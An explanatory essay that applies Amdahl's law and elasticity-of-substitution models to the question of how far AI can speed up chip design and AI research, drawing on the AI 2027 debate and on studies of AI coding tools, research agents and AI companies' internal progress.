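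Yudkowsky also gave two estimates for AI research that are hard to fit into Amdahl's formula. He thought computers a thousand times as fast would speed up progress at most fivefold, while researchers who thought a thousand times as fast might speed it up fiftyfold. With fixed shares, a fivefold gain means computing takes about 80 percent of the time, and a fiftyfold gain means thinking takes about 98 percent. These shares add up to more than 100 percent, so both estimates can be right only if researchers change how they work. Yudkowsky expected very fast researchers to do this by running smaller experiments to avoid waiting. A bound calculated from the original shares would then be too low.

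### Would better placement change the rhythm?

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised the question again on the forum LessWrong, after Google reported its results with machine-learning placement. He guessed that the results were not a big deal. He expected a one-time improvement of something like 10 percent in how much AI training a dollar buys, not an improvement of that size every year.

Others on the forum thought it could matter more. One argued that even small improvements count in such an important and centralised industry, and that a tool saving months of work makes it easier for new companies to enter.

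Kokotajlo then asked how much time automated design could save. In his hypothetical example, design takes one year and scaling up production takes two. If software cuts design to one month, the total falls from 36 months to 25, a speedup of 1.44.

A chip engineer replied that such a cut was unrealistic, because placement is only one part of design and he did not expect automated verification within ten years. He also doubted that companies would release chips sooner. He thought that if physical design took no time, they would spend the time saved on new RTL. If verification took 11 months instead of 12, he would use the extra month to revise the design or run more simulations, though a cut to six months might be worth paying for. He thought the industry would keep its usual release cycle of one to two years even if the wait after tape-out disappeared.

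The engineer's explanation for constant design cycles doesn't depend on Amdahl's law. The company chooses the release date, and engineers do as much work as fits before it. This is one engineer's opinion, though, and a competitor that could release better chips every six months would have a strong reason to do so.

### What keeps the doubling time constant?

The growing-work explanation has the same weakness that the commenter found in Jed's account. It requires the computing work for each generation of chips to double exactly when computer speed doubles, which would be a strange coincidence. If the work grew 1.9-fold per generation, the 24-month cycle would shrink to about 16 months after 20 generations. If it grew 2.1-fold, the cycle would lengthen to about 44 months.

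The match between computing work and computer speed is less surprising if managers set the schedule first. Engineers can always run more simulations or try more layouts, and the faster their computers are, the more of this they do before the deadline. Computing work then keeps pace with computer speed because the design cycle is constant, rather than the cycle staying constant because the two keep pace.

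Market demand could also determine the pace of progress. Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that buyers might respond to multiples of computing power, so that Intel spent only what it needed to reach the next multiple. A company that could double speed in 12 months might then spend less on research and still take 24 months.

Manufacturing may also set the pace of progress. According to The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble*, Intel alternated between a chip with smaller transistors one year and an improved design the next. Its first chips with 14-nanometre transistors arrived in 2014, nearly a year late, and the next reduction in transistor size was also delayed. The Economist reports that new manufacturing methods had proved harder than the industry expected. The computers used to design chips were still improving, so slower computers cannot explain these delays.

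Faster design also does little to speed up factory construction. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* estimates that improvements in chip technology take months to have an effect, while expanding chip production takes years because companies have to build new plants. A design team that finishes early may have to wait for a new manufacturing process, even if its own work is fully automated.

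It is also doubtful that the human half stays fixed, because tools have taken over human work. If each generation of tools removes a quarter of the remaining human time, which starts at 12 months, while the computing half keeps halving, the first four cycles last 24, 15, 9.75 and 6.6 months. The total never exceeds 72 months, however many cycles follow, so progress accelerates without limit even though only half the work was automated at the start. The bound therefore holds only if some part of the cycle stops shrinking. Fabrication is a good candidate, but it takes only months, so it cannot by itself explain a two-year rhythm.

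Progress can also look steady while cycles become shorter and the gain per generation shrinks. Doubling performance every 24 months gives the same long-run growth as improving it by 41 percent every 12 months, so transistor counts alone would not show such a change.

### Records that would decide between the explanations

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that each side of the debate write down how much progress it expects from a given investment, so that others can rule out versions that don't fit the historical record. For chips, the explanations predict different things about the design cycle.

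| Explanation | Expected pattern as computers get faster |
|---|---|
| Human work and other fixed delays limit the cycle | Cycles get shorter, then level off, and computing takes a shrinking share of them |
| Designs need more computing each generation | Cycles and computing's share stay about the same, but an old design would take much less time on new computers |
| Release dates set the rhythm | Teams run more simulations in the same time, and cycles shorten only when competition or prices change |
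| Factories set the rhythm | Finished designs wait for the new process, and cycles lengthen when it is late |

Nobody seems to have published a long series of design-cycle lengths that would separate these patterns. For each chip, a useful series would include when work began, when the design was ready for tape-out, when the factory was ready for it and when the company had planned to sell it. It would also include team size, the computing used and the time engineers spent waiting for results on the critical path. Without the waiting time, a company that doubled its simulations out of necessity would look the same as one that did so because it had time to spare.

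Successive chips made with the same manufacturing process would be especially informative, because the factory does not have to develop anything new between them. If teams with much faster computers still took as long to design chips of similar size, a late factory process could not be the reason. A company could also give one of two similar teams computers several years older than the other's and compare when they finish. That would be close to Yudkowsky's thought experiment, but few companies would accept the delay.

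## Does Amdahl's law limit how far AI can speed up AI research?

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and other forecasters published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and then surpass people at all mental work. The same month, the software engineer Steve Newman (2025) argued in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* that the forecast needed implausibly large speedups.

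AI 2027 describes four milestones after today's systems. A superhuman coder can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. A superhuman AI researcher can do the best human researcher's whole job, also much faster and more cheaply. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than any person at AI research. An artificial superintelligence is much better than the best person at every mental task.

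The forecasters estimated how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help. Their medians were 3.4, 19 and 95 years, or about 117 years in all. They then divided these times by an AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than without it. The multiplier was 5 for the superhuman coder, 25 and 250 for the two AI researchers, and 2,000 for superintelligence.

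Newman objected that AI research consists of many activities, including cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing safety. Suppose there are 200, each taking at least 0.1 percent of the work. Suppose also that AI is far better than people at 150 and somewhat better at 40, but hardly helps with the other 10. Those 10 take at least 1 percent of the work, so research can become at most 100 times as fast.

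How much this matters to the forecast depends on the share of the work that AI does not speed up. The table applies Amdahl's formula to the forecasters' medians. It simplifies their calculation by assuming that, throughout each step, the rest of the work is sped up by the multiplier of the AI that the step starts with.

| Share not sped up | Coder to researcher (years) | Researcher to superintelligent researcher (years) | To superintelligence (years) | Total (years) |
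|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| 1 percent | 0.71 | 0.94 | 1.33 | 3.0 |
| 10 percent | 0.95 | 2.58 | 9.84 | 13.4 |

A remainder of 1 percent rules out the largest multipliers but delays superintelligence by only about a year, while a remainder of 10 percent delays it by more than eleven years. Newman also doubted the underlying medians, which rest on a long series of guesses.

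### Better experiments

AI 2027 had anticipated the objection. It imagined an AI that chooses experiments brilliantly but does not speed up carrying them out, which takes half of researchers' time. Amdahl's formula limits the overall speedup to two times, but AI 2027 argued that better choices could push it higher.

Suppose a result takes ten experiments, each with five weeks of planning and analysis and five weeks to run. If AI makes the planning and analysis instant, the work takes 50 weeks instead of 100. If AI also chooses experiments well enough that only four are needed, the work takes 20 weeks, a fivefold speedup. Chip teams gain in the same way when a better first layout needs fewer rounds of timing closure.

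Newman replied that this works for two activities that multiply each other's value, but that AI research involves many activities, not all of which can compensate for one another. He also expected AI to learn to choose experiments long after it learned to run them, so the compensation would come late. Lifland disagreed in the comments. He regarded research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth doing, as a single skill that improves all research, and he saw early, weak signs that AI could acquire it.

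Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to estimate how much taste could add. He guessed that the best employee of an AI company gets about ten times as much out of a given amount of computing as the median employee. An AI that exceeded the best employee by two such tenfold gaps would get 100 times as much as that employee. Greenblatt admitted that this extrapolation looks aggressive, and nobody has measured the tenfold gap it starts from.

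### Milestones that include the slow tasks

Greenblatt's main reply was that Newman had misread the milestones. A superhuman AI researcher can by definition do everything that would otherwise hold up research, including the ten activities in Newman's example. Even if it were only as good as people at those ten, and running more copies didn't help, it would still work 30 times as fast as a person, which would raise the ceiling from 100 to 3,000.

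He illustrated this with pure mathematics, which he assumed needs no computing. If someone made a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians and ran them at 1,000 times human speed, he would expect progress to be more than 1,000 times as fast. Mathematics also involves many different tasks, but the copies could do all of them. Newman answered that speed and numbers may not help where quality matters most, since many fast researchers who choose poor experiments might achieve little. Greenblatt replied that an AI with that weakness would not have reached the milestone. He thought any remaining limit had to come from outside the researchers, mainly from the computing power available for experiments.

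Kokotajlo agreed with Greenblatt and thought the forecast had accounted for bottlenecks, though he stressed how uncertain it was. He accepted another of Newman's criticisms, that people tend to underestimate how long projects take. Lifland explained that the multiplier covers everything researchers and engineers at AI companies now do to improve AI's research ability, except possibly data collection.

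Newman largely conceded the point in a follow-up. He had taken "AI researcher" to mean a job title that covers only part of the work. Under the broader definition, he no longer expected Amdahl's law to limit progress after each milestone, but thought the milestones might take longer to reach. He still found the largest multipliers hard to believe, but said his intuition might be wrong.

Under the broader definition, the delay still occurs, but earlier. If AI developers need five extra years to automate the last ten activities, the superhuman researcher arrives five years later, and Amdahl's law applies to the partly automated work until then. Newman and the forecasters therefore still disagree about how unevenly AI will improve. Lifland expects few lasting gaps because coding projects that take months are also vague, with few intermediate results that a program can check. In Lifland's view,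 an AI that learns to handle them should soon manage other vague work. Newman thinks progress on messy tasks could lag well behind progress on neat ones.

His original argument applies most strongly to the superhuman coder milestone, because its definition covers only engineering. If the superhuman coder codes 30 times as fast as people and everything else stays the same, coding must take 83 percent of AI research time for the multiplier to reach five. If coding takes half, the multiplier is 1.9, unless easily produced code also improves or replaces other work. Greenblatt granted that uneven skills matter at this stage but doubted that they would change the forecast much.

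### One formula for the dispute

If coding becomes almost free, a lab can try ten variants of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to build, so some of that slow thinking was useful but not strictly necessary. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. If one input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to the other, a buyer who minimises costs will use about σ percent more of it relative to the other.

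Let *a* and *b* be the amounts of two equally important inputs, such as the work done on two kinds of research task. With a constant elasticity of substitution, output is

*Y* = (½ *a*^*r* + ½ *b*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

Both inputs start at 1, so output is also 1. The table shows what happens if *a* increases and *b* stays the same.

| Elasticity σ | Output if *a* rises 100-fold | Output if *a* is unlimited |
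|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.61 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 0.83 | 5.9 | 29 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | no limit |

At zero elasticity, research needs the inputs in fixed proportions. If every test takes one technician and one machine, one technician with 100 machines can still run only one test at a time.

An elasticity of one half gives Amdahl's law. Suppose two tasks each take half of a project's time. If one becomes 100 times as fast, the project takes 0.005 + 0.5 = 0.505 of its old time, so it is 1.98 times as fast. At this elasticity *r* is −1, which makes output the harmonic mean of the two speeds, so the formula gives the same number.

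At an elasticity of one, output is the geometric mean of the two inputs, √(*ab*). Each 100-fold increase in the fast input, *a*, multiplies output by ten, so the slow input never sets a ceiling. Any elasticity below one puts a ceiling on output, but at 0.83 it is so high that a 100-fold increase in *a* brings output to only a fifth of it.

### Research as a chain of tasks

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), applies this formula to research in general. Jones describes research as a set of tasks that all contribute to the result, so the tasks done worst hold back the rest. In the extreme case, the result is only as good as the worst task, as when one faulty part destroys a rocket. He notes that Amdahl's law is a milder version of this case, with an elasticity of one half.

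In his model, unlike Amdahl's, a laboratory can move its budget between tasks. Suppose ten researchers divide their time equally between two tasks, and AI then does one of them instantly and for free. If no one changes tasks, the speedup is two. If all ten move to the other task and do it twice as fast, the speedup is four. At this elasticity, moving the whole budget squares the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law.

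In Jones's main example, people account for two thirds of research spending and machines for the rest. If AI and other machines become infinitely productive and take over a quarter of people's tasks, the remaining human work is half of the original spending, and progress can become at most four times as fast. If they take over 90 percent, the remaining human work is a fifteenth of the original spending, and progress can become at most 225 times as fast. However productive machines are, progress can't become ten times as fast until they do about half of what people do now.

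Jones draws on an earlier study he wrote with Ahmadpoor, which estimated the strength of such bottlenecks in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The median elasticity was close to one half. But that study looked at teams of people with different abilities, and machines may combine with people differently.

He also points to his own field, economics, where a computer now does in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet the field has not advanced at anything like that rate. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if such calculations were 5 percent of economic research, making them a billion times as fast would raise output less than threefold even at an elasticity of one. The example shows that the calculations were a small part of the work, but not how well they can replace the rest.

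*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives the ceiling on the speedup of AI research for any elasticity of substitution σ below one. If AI can do a share *f* of the tasks and researchers move to the others, the ceiling is 1/(1 − *f*) raised to the power 1/(1 − σ).

| Share of tasks AI can do | Amdahl's ceiling, nobody moves | Researchers move, σ = 0 | Researchers move, σ = 0.5 | Researchers move, σ = 0.61 |
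|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 100 | about 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | about 130,000 |

Even if 1 percent of the work stays slow, the speedup could therefore be far greater than Newman's factor of 100. But the largest speedups require unlimited AI labour. They also require 100 people to be able to do a task 100 times as fast as one person, which is plausible for checking thousands of separate results but not for making a single decision or running a month-long experiment.

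### Why the estimates for AI research disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and the computing used for research. They used data on wages, staff and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering 27 company-years. One version of their model gave 2.58, which means the two inputs are good substitutes. The other gave −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

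An invented example shows how the same data can support both results. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company then uses 380 times as much of it per employee. That implies an elasticity of about 2.6. But suppose its largest models now also take 1,000 times as much computing to train. An experiment at that scale is then 100 times as expensive relative to wages, yet the company still runs 38% as many per employee as before. Researchers evidently did little to replace the expensive experiments, and the elasticity is about 0.2.

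The right version depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, which Whitfill and Wu do not settle. Their data are also weak. They had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. If the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, especially the one based on large experiments.

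Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, but for a different pair of inputs. It measures how well research tasks substitute for one another, and how well AI labour substitutes for human labour. The 0.61 comes from Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy. Such models rely partly on estimates of how machines replace workers across whole economies, which may not apply well to AI laboratories. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing needed for experiments, so his results could not reveal the limit that Whitfill and Wu were looking for.

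*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds data as another input that could run short. Ideas might substitute well for computing but poorly for new data, so no single elasticity of substitution can settle the dispute.

### A remainder that keeps shrinking

Amdahl's law sets a fixed limit on the speedup only while the automated share of the work stays fixed. Tadepalli asks what happens if AI progress keeps raising that share while computing power and human staff stay constant.

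Tadepalli estimates the share from the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than the current length and none that are longer. He infers from the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. If people still do 10 percent of the work, one doubling cuts their share to 4 percent and the next to 1.6 percent.

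Research also gets harder as easy ideas run out, so automating a rising share of it is not enough for lasting acceleration. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, the ceiling on the speedup must at least double too. In Tadepalli's central estimate, it rises about elevenfold. AI systems must also do at least twice as much research per unit of computing, because a fixed number of chips has to cover ever more tasks. He estimates that this efficiency rises by a factor of 2.1, which is barely enough.

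Progress accelerated without end in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, though he warns against reading this as a probability because the inputs are very uncertain. Uncertainty about the elasticity explained only 2 percent of the variation in whether progress accelerated this way, while uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves explained 45 percent. If his assumptions hold, the part of the work left to humans shrinks so fast that its exact effect at any moment hardly matters.

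Those assumptions leave out the kind of task that worried Newman. Approving a risky training run might take a person ten minutes, so the model treats it as long since automated, but a company may still insist that a person do it. METR's tasks also come from software and research work that is easy to score. If people keep 2 percent of the work for reasons unrelated to how long it takes, their share can't fall below that, and the limit on the speedup stops rising.

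### Novel decisions

*The Novelty Bottleneck* gives a reason some work might stay with people. It treats a project as a long series of decisions and assumes that an AI agent cannot predict a fixed fraction of them from its existing knowledge. People have to make those decisions, check the agent's output, correct its errors and divide the work into suitable pieces. All four kinds of effort grow in proportion to the project's size. A better agent reduces the human effort per decision, but doubling the project's size still doubles the human work.

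If 90 percent of scientific work is routine and the other 10 percent is a sequence of insights that each depend on the last, automating the routine work can make research at most ten times as fast. The paper also accounts for the work of coordinating people whose agents produce increasing output. In its example with invented numbers, agents that make each person ten times as productive reduce the best team size from 100 to 18, but the project finishes only 1.8 times as fast.

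The paper acknowledges that most of this follows directly from its assumptions. Its simulations use the same assumptions, so they cannot test them. According to the paper, the result would fail if an agent learned during a project, so that fewer decisions were new to it, if a program could check the output, or if one general instruction could settle thousands of smaller decisions. The paper also accepts that an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could get through a year of insights in a few days. Its bound therefore holds only while people have to supply the insights, and AI 2027 predicts that this will change.

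The paper's claim that more agents don't help with sequential work has some experimental support. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) timed teams of AI agents on tasks with different structures. Larger teams gained almost nothing when each step depended on the last. Even on highly parallel tasks, their speedup was well below what Amdahl's law allows. This is evidence against large gains from running a billion copies, but not against large gains from a single copy that works 30 times as fast.

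### Waiting for biology

Biomedical research has delays that no amount of thinking can shorten. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) models a three-year project with 24 months of mental work and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are spent waiting for biological processes, such as cells growing or tumours developing.

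They assumed that advanced AI could make mental work 100 times as fast and laboratory work, excluding waiting time, 25 times as fast. The project then takes 3.6 months, a speedup of ten. Waiting grows from 8 percent of the project to 83 percent, and even if everything else took no time, the speedup would be only 12. If AI speeds up only the mental work, the speedup is three. With today's tools, which they estimated double the speed of both kinds of work, it is 1.8.

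The factors of 100 and 25 come from published results on selected tasks, such as writing encyclopedia articles or picking bacterial colonies, and some are companies' own claims. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers whether such speedups were plausible for projects they had led. Seven thought the figures were too high for carrying out experiments, and seven thought they were too high for generating hypotheses. The researchers were more open to large gains in writing and publishing papers. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit, but most saw little problem in needing people to set the direction of research. That view fits poorly with the novelty bottleneck, though eight people are too few for firm conclusions.

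By design, the study leaves out simulations that could replace biological experiments. A simulation good enough to replace the three-month wait would remove the ceiling of 12.

### What would settle the argument?

To defend a ceiling on the speedup, a sceptic has to name a task that stays slow and show that research can't do without it. One of the biomedical researchers described a project that measured an effect three months after treatment. That wait is unavoidable because the research question is about the effect at three months. Peer review is a weaker example, because other researchers can often use a result before a journal publishes it, so the delay need not hold up the next project. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours per round.

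The sceptic also has to show that the slow tasks take up enough of the work to matter. Newman asked for a full list of the activities that go into a new AI model. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has since divided its model research into 378 categories and weighted them by staff time, but it has published only totals.

Those who expect much larger speedups have to show that AI can do the slow tasks well, or that research can reach equally good results with less of them. A laboratory could test this by giving similar teams different numbers of large experiments or human reviews and comparing what they achieve. Jones suggests a similar test using benchmarks, in which researchers would vary the work put into each task and measure the effect on the result. He points to PaperBench, which divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately gradable tasks. But replication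 does not involve choosing what to study, so it could not show whether AI has the research taste that Lifland expects.

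## What do measurements of partly automated software and research work show?

Programmers started using AI earlier than people in most other professions, and their tools keep dated records of each step. A developer saves a set of changes as a commit, submits finished changes to colleagues for review as a pull request, and eventually publishes a new version of the program as a release. Researchers can use these records to check whether faster coding leads to more finished software. AI research is harder to measure, but some figures now exist for it too.

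### From commits to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. The study covered autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that complete an assigned task alone.

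With all three kinds of tool, developers made 2.8 times as many commits as before. They worked on 1.5 times as many projects but published only 1.3 times as many releases.

Suppose Amdahl's law were the only reason for this difference, so that coding became 2.8 times as fast and the whole project 1.3 times as fast. Solving the formula for the automated share gives

*f* = (1 − 1/*S*) / (1 − 1/*s*) = (1 − 1/1.3) / (1 − 1/2.8) = 0.36

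Coding would then take 36 percent of project time, so even instant coding would make a project only 1.56 times as fast. The result depends on which count represents coding.

| Count taken as the automated stage | Increase | Implied automated share | Maximum end-to-end speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | 24% | 1.32 |
| Files changed | 3.9 times | 31% | 1.45 |
| Commits | 2.8 times | 36% | 1.56 |
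| Pull requests | 2.5 times | 38% | 1.63 |

These shares look plausible beside the 2019 Microsoft survey, in which developers spent 15 percent of their time on coding and 44 percent on all implementation tasks. But they are weak estimates, because counts of commits and releases don't measure how long the work takes. A developer who runs three projects at once with AI agents may publish more releases without finishing any project sooner.

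Releases also differ in size. If each release now contains 20 percent more useful work, output has grown 1.56-fold, and the implied share based on commits rises from 36 to 56 percent. If half of the extra releases are trivial, useful output has grown only 1.15-fold, and the share falls to 20 percent. The extra commits may also be worth less. If half of them contribute nothing, coding is 1.9 times as fast, not 2.8 times, which raises the share from 36 to 49 percent.

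There is some evidence that much of the extra output has little value. Demirer and colleagues also counted new programs in Apple's App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, especially in the Apple and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. A growing share fail to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data can't separate these explanations. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use.

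Delay could explain part of the gap between commits and releases, since a program started with AI help may not be ready yet. If delay were the main cause, the gap should be smaller for autocomplete, the oldest tool, which has been widely available since 2022. But autocomplete raised commits by 36 percent and releases by only 10 percent, and the same formula gives it an implied share of 34 percent, close to the figure for all the tools together. Delay could still be the main cause if the study followed developers for too short a time after they adopted autocomplete.

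Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, half the value that corresponds to Amdahl's law. At that elasticity, with two equally important inputs, unlimited AI output would raise a stage's result by only 26 percent. The estimate relies on the same counts as the implied share, so it has the same weaknesses.

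### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The data also included logs of when and how heavily each developer used AI tools.

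The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Other changes at the company may have caused some of this increase, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output with their earlier output, using developers whose AI use had not changed as a control. Their preferred estimate is that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46. Two other methods, which average over the months since adoption, gave only about 1.14 and 1.18, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. They think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

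Developers submitted about 12 percent more pull requests when they first started using AI, about 50 percent more after three months and about twice as many after nine. A study that ended after a few weeks would have missed most of the gain. The gain was much larger in newer parts of the company's code (44 percent on average) than in parts from before 2022 (12 percent, which could be due to chance).

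Engineers don't seem to have met their managers' target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. But between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and its cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

The company also changed how it checked the work. It had more developers and each produced more, so the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

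The number of pull requests with a written human review rose only about 1.7-fold (3.1 × 21/39). If the company had kept its old standard of reviewing 39 percent of pull requests this way, and reviewers could write no more reviews than they did, the total could have grown only 1.7-fold, or about 1.1-fold per developer. This estimate is rough because reviewers might have found more time if the company had insisted. But it suggests that most of the doubling depended on less human checking per change, as well as on faster coding.

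Whether this was a good trade depends on what the missing reviews would have found. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, and soon after an AI-written change, they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They had no data on outages, undiscovered defects or how hard the code will be to maintain, so problems may still appear later.

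AI-written changes also took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to acceptance than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. This fits the queueing models of overloaded checking, though the AI-written changes may have been more complicated.

Reduced review also occurs outside this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Among contributors the paper classes as operators of agent fleets, the rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. These contributors received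 less review than others even before they had agents, so AI cannot explain the whole difference.

*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests made with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors who owned little of a project's code had their AI-assisted changes accepted faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. In such projects, faster acceptance is poor evidence that the whole process is faster, because people may have skipped review.

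### How well do people judge their own speedup?

Many of the largest productivity figures come from people's own estimates, which can be badly wrong. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks and could use AI for some of them, chosen at random. Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the developers expected AI to make them 24 percent faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

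The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the 10 developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18 percent less time to finish tasks, and the 47 new developers took 4 percent less. Both margins of error include zero.

METR considers even these results unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off others. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task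 had taken.

The second trial therefore cannot show whether people have become better at judging their speedup. In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how much more value they produced with AI. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, although METR has doubts about numbers this high.

The speedup on a task can also differ from the value AI adds. Suppose AI lets a researcher build an interactive chart in one hour that would have taken 20 hours by hand. AI made the task 20 times as fast, but if the researcher would never have made the chart by hand, the benefit is the value of the chart rather than 19 saved hours. The project may finish an hour later because of the time spent on it.

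### Can agents complete a research project?

Software releases don't show whether AI can do the less routine parts of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as they would grade submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

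One question was how to describe and control the personas of language models, and the other was how to detect when new tabular data no longer resemble the data a model was built to handle. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and separate computing credits for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering without help, although most of the researchers Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

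The authors mainly criticized the agents' judgment. Both agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model and, when those failed, concluded that no such signal would work. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

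Faster engineering helped little here because the agents did not use the time it saved. AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human experts later criticised, and the agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of trying a different approach.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different agent program, and saw similar failures. Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Opus 5.5, so the results may understate what current agents can do.

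It is also unclear how much these failures matter to an AI company. Kirgis and colleagues point out that some of the work of building frontier models may consist of improving a measurable score, which agents do much better. People can also choose the question, leave the engineering to an agent and stop it if it is on the wrong track. The two agents failed to finish a project alone, but they might still have saved a researcher weeks of work.

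### Progress inside AI companies

AI companies publish large figures for how much work their models do. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic said Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

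Neither figure is a speedup. To calculate a speedup from the 80 percent figure, Anthropic would have to know how much of its research time went into coding, how much faster the code now gets written, and how long people take to check it.

OpenAI's agents needed human intervention in over half of the 4- to 8-hour tasks they completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Waiting for a person can delay a task far more than the help itself does, as with weekly design reviews in chip projects.

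The best evidence on how fast a whole company is progressing comes from a METR investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

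METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.72 times as fast as before (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Staff mostly used AI as an assistant, not to do research on its own, so the result is compatible with the failures that Kirgis and colleagues saw.

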